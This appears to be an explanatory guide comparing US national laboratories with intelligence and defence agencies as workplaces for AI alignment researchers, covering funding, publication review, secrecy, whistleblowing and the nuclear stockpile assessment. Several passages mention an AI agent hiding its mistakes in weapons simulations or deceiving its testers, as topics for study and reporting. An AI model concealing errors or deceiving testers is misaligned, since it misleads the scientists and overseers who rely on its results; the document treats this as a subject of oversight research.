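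The student would be sensible to accept an offer if at least half the time is for research on model behaviour, the work is open, and the money lasts two years. If most of the job is estimating errors in materials models, a university or developer is a better place to start. The student could then apply for computing time at a laboratory, or return with more experience for a staff post.

### A non-citizen evaluator at a developer

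A researcher might test frontier models for a developer, live in the United States on a work visa and come from a country outside the four named in the 2025 law. This person could not test models for nuclear risks with NNSA, because that work requires a clearance. They could take a staff post at an Office of Science laboratory, but it would be slow to arrange, because an H-1B visa is tied to the sponsoring employer and the laboratory would have to file a new petition.

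A more realistic first step is a visiting appointment of several months at Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, with the developer still paying the evaluator's salary. The evaluator should confirm that the project accepts foreign nationals and ask an immigration lawyer whether the visa permits the arrangement. The visit would give access to specialists in attacking AI systems and perhaps to unclassified computing, but not to the classified criteria that NNSA uses to judge whether answers are dangerous.

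Which models the evaluator may test matters more here than how much time is available for AI. Testing only their employer's model would add little to what they already do in their present job. Rival developers may object to giving a competitor's employee access, so open-weight models are the easiest to study together. The evaluator should get written agreement on publication from both the laboratory and the developer, because either could otherwise withhold an embarrassing result.

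Funding also affects how much others will trust the work. If the developer pays for the visit, the published results should disclose it. The evaluator should ask the center how much of its work is for defence or security agencies, and whether a project that starts as open research could later become restricted. If it did, the evaluator might have to leave and lose access to the data.

The visit is worth making if it covers models from more than one source and both institutions agree to publication. Without those terms, the evaluator can do more by staying at the developer and designing tests for American colleagues with security clearances to run on classified systems. Those colleagues can report which tests worked without revealing classified material, if a classification officer approves the report.

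## How does working at a laboratory differ from working at a defense or intelligence agency?

Researchers at a laboratory generally have more say over what they study than researchers at the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), and they can publish far more of their work. The difference is greatest at an open-science laboratory such as Berkeley, which resembles a university. It is smaller at Livermore and the other weapons laboratories, because much of their work is classified.

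The table below compares Berkeley and Livermore with the two intelligence agencies and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The entries describe what is typical, and most have exceptions.

| | Berkeley | Livermore | CIA and NSA | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | University of California | A contractor company | Federal government | Federal government, usually for a fixed term |
| Who chooses projects | Sponsors, plus a small internal fund | Sponsors, plus a large internal fund | The agency | Programme managers, with their superiors' approval |
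| Publication | Normal | Open work only, after review | Rare, with a lifelong duty of review | Common for the outside researchers it funds |
| Leaders | Scientists who often stay for years | Scientists who often stay for years | A presidential appointee (CIA) or a senior officer (NSA) | Often change with the administration |
| Promotion | Research record | Research record and internal reputation | Government grade | Little, because terms are short |
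| Outside science | Constant contact | Wide for open work, narrow for classified work | Limited | Constant contact |
| Secrecy between colleagues | Little | Need-to-know on classified work | Need-to-know on most work, and some staff under cover | Depends on the programme |
| Reporting danger | Contractor rules, with a right to sue | The same, with gaps for intelligence work | Inspectors general and Congress, with no right to sue | The main whistleblower law for civil servants |

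### Employers, leaders and promotion

Laboratory staff work for the laboratory's management and operating contractor, so they lack civil service job protection and rely instead on the contractor's policies and state employment law. CIA staff are federal employees but have less protection than most, because the National Security Act lets the agency's director dismiss any of them when the director considers it in the national interest.

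DARPA usually hires programme managers for three to five years. They design research programmes and pay universities and companies to carry them out. An alignment researcher who took such a job might direct more money than almost any laboratory scientist, but would do little research personally.

Laboratory directors often outlast the officials above them. Thom Mason took over Los Alamos in 2018 and John Wagner took over Idaho in 2020, and both were still in charge in April 2025, when *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) quoted them. That same month, President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led NSA for 14 months. New presidents also normally choose a new CIA director. Frequent changes at the top make it harder to protect a ten-year project, though they need not disrupt every research group.

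Berkeley Lab promotes scientists largely on their papers, the funding they win and the opinions of outside experts. Civilians at the CIA and NSA move up through government grades, and the higher grades often involve managing people, though both agencies have senior posts for technical specialists. Military officers advance by rank and usually change posts every few years, so an officer who starts a research project may leave before it is finished.

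### Who chooses the research?

Most laboratory scientists work on what a sponsor has agreed to pay for. FedScoop reported, for example, that teams in the Genesis Mission formed around challenges that DOE's offices had picked. The main exception is laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), an internal fund for projects that the laboratory selects. LDRD is probably the best source of money for alignment research that no sponsor has requested.

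A laboratory raises the fund by adding a uniform percentage to the cost of its other work, including work for outside agencies:

LDRD rate = LDRD spending ÷ the laboratory's other costs, excluding major construction

In fiscal year 2025 Livermore spent $176.8 million on LDRD, or 5.9% of the $2,986 million it spent on other work. A sponsor whose project cost $1 million therefore paid about $59,000 more for research it had not chosen. Congress caps this rate at 6% for most laboratories but requires the weapons laboratories to spend between 5% and 7%, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The averages below are calculated from that report.

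| Laboratory | LDRD rate | Spending | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 5.92% | $176.8 million | 247 | $716,000 |
| Los Alamos | 5.54% | $227.3 million | 443 | $513,000 |
| Sandia | 5.48% | $265.4 million | 536 | $495,000 |
| Oak Ridge | 3.07% | $65.4 million | 217 | $301,000 |
| Berkeley | 2.43% | $29.3 million | 121 | $242,000 |
| Fermilab | 0.74% | $3.0 million | 28 | $108,000 |
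| All 17 | 4.25% | $1,006.8 million | 2,648 | $380,000 |

The three weapons laboratories accounted for two-thirds of the spending. The average Livermore project had about three times as much money that year as the average Berkeley project, though Berkeley researchers have more freedom in other ways. Berkeley could more than double its fund without reaching the legal cap, but its sponsors would then pay more for the same work.

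Individual researchers or small teams propose many of the laboratory-directed research projects. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order that took effect in August, requires that they propose "a significant number" of the projects selected. The laboratory chooses projects through internal review by scientists or technical managers. DOE's local office approves the overall plan at least every five years but no longer has to agree to each project, a requirement under the previous order.

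Suppose a Livermore researcher wants to find out whether an AI agent running weapons simulations will hide its mistakes. The project is relevant to the laboratory's mission and could fit within the normal three-year limit. An average year's funding would probably pay for one or two researchers and some of their equipment. The reviewers may know more about plasma physics than about language models, so the researcher would need to explain why ordinary software checks could miss the problem.

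The researcher could not use LDRD money to supplement an existing Genesis Mission project, and generally could not use it to start work that needs other funding to reach its technical goals. DOE makes an exception for cooperative research and development agreements, so an AI developer could supply an unfinished version of its model under such an agreement while LDRD paid for the laboratory's part of the work. After three years, the researcher would still have to find a sponsor.

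The Pentagon's own research laboratories have had similar funds with lower caps. According to ExecutiveGov, the two main defence programmes had caps of 3% and 2.5% when GAO, the congressional auditor, compared the funds. The CIA and NSA do not publish comparable figures.

### Review before publication

A scientist at Livermore or Los Alamos submits a draft to the laboratory before sending it to a journal or conference. A trained reviewer checks it for classified information, and others look for export-controlled technology, patentable inventions and a partner's trade secrets. Open research on AI usually passes, though the review can delay a paper. Berkeley does no classified work, so its researchers face fewer checks, mostly about patents, export rules and agreements with sponsors.

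At the CIA, the duty to seek review covers more kinds of writing and lasts for life. Current and former staff must submit anything they intend to publish about intelligence, including books, opinion articles and speeches. The agency can object to classified material in drafts by either group. It can also stop current employees from publishing unclassified material that it thinks would interfere with their jobs or the agency's work.

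In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the lifelong duty of CIA officers to submit their writing for review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the justices still let it take all his earnings from the book. NSA imposes a similar lifelong duty, and a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

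The Pentagon reviews its employees' writing for conflicts with policy as well as for secrets. This would affect a DARPA programme manager more than the university researchers the manager funds, because the researchers can usually publish unclassified basic research without approval.

Some laboratory staff accept the same lifelong review of their writing as intelligence officers. Anyone who gains access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must sign an agreement to submit related writing for review, even after leaving. A Livermore researcher who joined an intelligence project for a year could still need approval decades later to write about the subject.

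### Secrecy between colleagues

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied Livermore's staff in the late 1980s for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He could not enter the classified areas, so he interviewed scientists elsewhere and took part in town life. Some of them had chosen Livermore over a university for its equipment and relaxed atmosphere. But they could not tell their families what they did all day, and they could discuss the details of a project only with colleagues who had a reason to know.

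Gusterson argued that, besides protecting information, these rules helped turn new physicists into members of the weapons community. Recruits went through a long background investigation and then shared secrets with a small group. Nuclear tests had a similar effect, because designers gained standing by taking a device through to a successful explosion. The scientists held varied political views, but they mostly treated the ethics of their work as a private matter of conscience and seldom argued about it in the office.

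In a later essay, Gusterson described how weapons scientists wrote classified reports for a small readership and often passed on knowledge by word of mouth. A designer could therefore be famous inside the laboratory and almost unknown outside it. Parts of this picture are out of date now that nuclear tests have stopped, but an alignment researcher doing classified work would still struggle to build a reputation outside the laboratory.

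The CIA can require more secrecy than a national laboratory, because some of its employees cannot reveal whom they work for. Livermore's staff can name their employer, attend open conferences and collaborate with universities on unclassified projects. They have less contact with foreign scientists than they once did, partly because of restrictions on admitting citizens of four countries. Congress set the restrictions to begin on 15 April 2025, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024).

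### Reporting a danger

DOE's rules protect contractor employees who report serious lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. Employees can report these problems to their employer, DOE or Congress, and they can refuse work they reasonably believe is dangerous. If the contractor retaliates, DOE can order it to reinstate them with back pay.

A separate federal law lets contractor employees take a retaliation complaint to an inspector general and then, if they get no remedy, to a federal court. It has exceptions for intelligence agencies, so it may not cover laboratory staff on intelligence projects.

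The main whistleblower law for civil servants does not cover staff at the CIA and NSA. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Reprisals are illegal, but employees cannot sue over them and must rely on reviews within the government.

In both settings, losing a security clearance can end a career. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that a federal appeals board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have generally declined to review them too. Laboratory staff also have reason to doubt how firmly DOE will protect them from retaliation. GAO found in 2016 that the department had issued only two violation notices to contractors for retaliation in 20 years.

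None of these rules was written with AI in mind. A warning that a model had corrupted a safety calculation at a plutonium plant would probably count as reporting a substantial and specific danger, but a warning that a model seemed to be deceiving its testers might not, especially if nobody could say what harm would follow.

### A strained relationship with DOE

A laboratory's freedom also depends on how closely DOE supervises it. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) titled its chapter on NNSA and the weapons laboratories "Broken Relationship."

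Congress had already set up a panel on the nuclear weapons complex, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies. Its 2014 report found the governance of the complex "inefficient and ineffective" and made 19 recommendations, according to OurEnergyPolicy (2017). The causes it listed included overlapping headquarters staffs and unclear lines of responsibility. NNSA's creation in 2000 was supposed to fix these problems, but it had "failed to provide the effective, mission-focused enterprise that Congress intended", according to a passage quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017).

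A commission on all 17 laboratories reached a similar verdict in 2015. *Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover 2016) reported that its co-chair T.J. Glauthier told Congress the laboratories' relationship with DOE was "broken". The commission blamed micromanagement and wanted more LDRD to restore the laboratories' autonomy, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Effectiveness of Laboratory Directed Research and Development*. But its co-chairs testified that the Office of Science laboratories had a better relationship with the department, E&E News reported. A researcher at Berkeley, an Office of Science laboratory, would therefore probably notice the problem less than one at Los Alamos.

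The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the commission's finding that too much oversight was the main problem. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* argued that the recommendations were unlikely to improve the most troubled laboratories. The record at Los Alamos supports the group's objection. A radiological accident that began there cost about $500 million, and the chairman of the House hearing attributed it to breakdowns in both federal oversight and the contractor's accountability.

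DOE has recently given the laboratories' managers more freedom. In March 2025, responding to proposals from all 17 directors, Energy Secretary Chris Wright raised the threshold for the department's full review of construction projects from $50 million to $300 million and reduced its control over pay plans. Wagner told Zhang that contract requirements had accumulated and constrained how the laboratories worked. Two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, warned that less supervision could lead to delays and overspending. The changes may help laboratories hire faster, but they give researchers no new right to choose projects or publish results.

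### The annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile

The weapons laboratories have one kind of independence that Congress has written into law. Each year their directors must judge whether the nuclear weapons they are responsible for are safe and reliable, and the government must pass on their reports unaltered. President Clinton created the process in 1995, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, as a way to find out whether the country could still do without testing. The steps below follow the current U.S. Code:

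1. Laboratory staff assess each type of weapon.
2. A "red team" that includes experts from the other two weapons laboratories challenges the findings. NNSA can also have Livermore make its own calculations about a Los Alamos warhead, or the reverse.
3. Each director reports by 1 December and must state whether a nuclear explosive test is necessary to resolve any problem.
4. The secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the President by 1 February "without change". They can add comments.
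5. The President forwards everything to Congress by 15 March. If that does not happen, the directors must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March.

The head of Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, makes a separate assessment. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) found that a full assessment cycle took about 14 months. It also noted that officials would not wait for the annual report if they found a problem that urgently required a test.

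Terry Wallace signed one of these letters as director of Los Alamos in 2018. He first heard from the managers of each warhead, his own red team and a team from Livermore. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018) says that nobody can change the letter once it leaves Los Alamos.

The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* also protects the directors personally by forbidding any official to punish or restrain them for giving the President or Congress their professional views of the stockpile. Ordinary employees have weaker protection. The Code's provision on NNSA's chain of command does not stop them from passing technical findings from authorised work to DOE, the President or Congress, but it contains no equivalent ban on reprisals.

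### How independent are the laboratories in practice?

The directors' independence has limits. Each director leads a contractor whose fee and chance of a contract extension depend partly on DOE's yearly grade. The laboratories also have a stake in what the directors conclude, because an ageing warhead can justify new research, while a finding that explosive tests are necessary could cast doubt on decades of spending on simulation. Review by rival laboratories helps, but all three laboratories depend on nuclear weapons funding. The reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check how frank the directors are.

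Weapons funding also shapes the research staff choose for themselves. Each laboratory reviewed its Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects for 2025, and DOE told Congress that spending on projects relevant to defence had at least matched the money raised from defence sponsors. An alignment researcher at Livermore may therefore need to show how a project would help national security, even for an otherwise open study.

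Prior approval may offer employees little protection, as James Doyle's experience shows. Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years when he published an article questioning the value of nuclear weapons. He wrote it in his own time, and the laboratory cleared it. After publication he challenged a decision that it contained classified information, and in 2014 the laboratory dismissed him. The Committee of Concerned Scientists (2014) wrote to the Secretary of Energy on his behalf, relying on news reports that linked the dismissal to the article. Another organisation called the dismissal "tacit retaliation". The critics' letters suggest that an employee who questions the laboratory's central mission takes a risk even after following the rules, though they do not prove the laboratory's motive.

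Since 2025 political leaders have also shown that they may act for reasons other than the laboratory directors' technical findings, which the President is free to disregard. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing, though his administration did not specify whether this meant explosions. The following March his nominee to lead Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, backed the latest finding that the arsenal was reliable without explosive tests, according to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). Wright told senators in May that the directors had reached the same conclusion again, but added that there "may be other reasons" for the President to want a test, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from the Russian state news agency TASS.

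A dispute over plutonium raises a similar concern. NNSA wants to speed up production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Two critics, Spaulding and Asplund (2026), argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that independent scientists from JASON, a group that advises the government, have found no ageing problem that would justify the rush. NNSA withheld an unclassified summary of the scientists' study until the summer of 2026, according to Spaulding (2026).

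### Is there anything similar for AI?

No official has a comparable duty to judge the safety of frontier models each year and send an unaltered report to the President. Developers write their own safety reports. Under the White House accord of September 2026, an outside evaluator's findings go to a committee of the company's board. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require DOE to advise Congress about advanced AI, but through the Secretary, a political appointee.

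The stockpile assessment may already cover some uses of AI. Each director must state whether the scientific tools behind the assessment, and their cybersecurity, are adequate. If weapons scientists come to rely on an AI model for simulation or analysis, the director will have to consider whether the model is trustworthy enough. An alignment researcher at a weapons laboratory who found that the model hid errors could give this evidence to the red team, and a summary might reach the President. This route would cover only AI that affects judgments about warheads.

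A broader assessment could start with the models that the government runs on classified networks. The laboratories would check each other's findings. Their directors would have the same protection as when they report on warheads, but they would report more than once a year because the models change quickly.

The harder problem is deciding what the directors should certify. According to GAO, the annual assessment determines whether a warhead still meets the standards it met when the laboratories first approved it. Researchers have no such standard for an AI model's honesty. The directors could avoid most of this difficulty by assessing only whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, since NNSA already has criteria for that.
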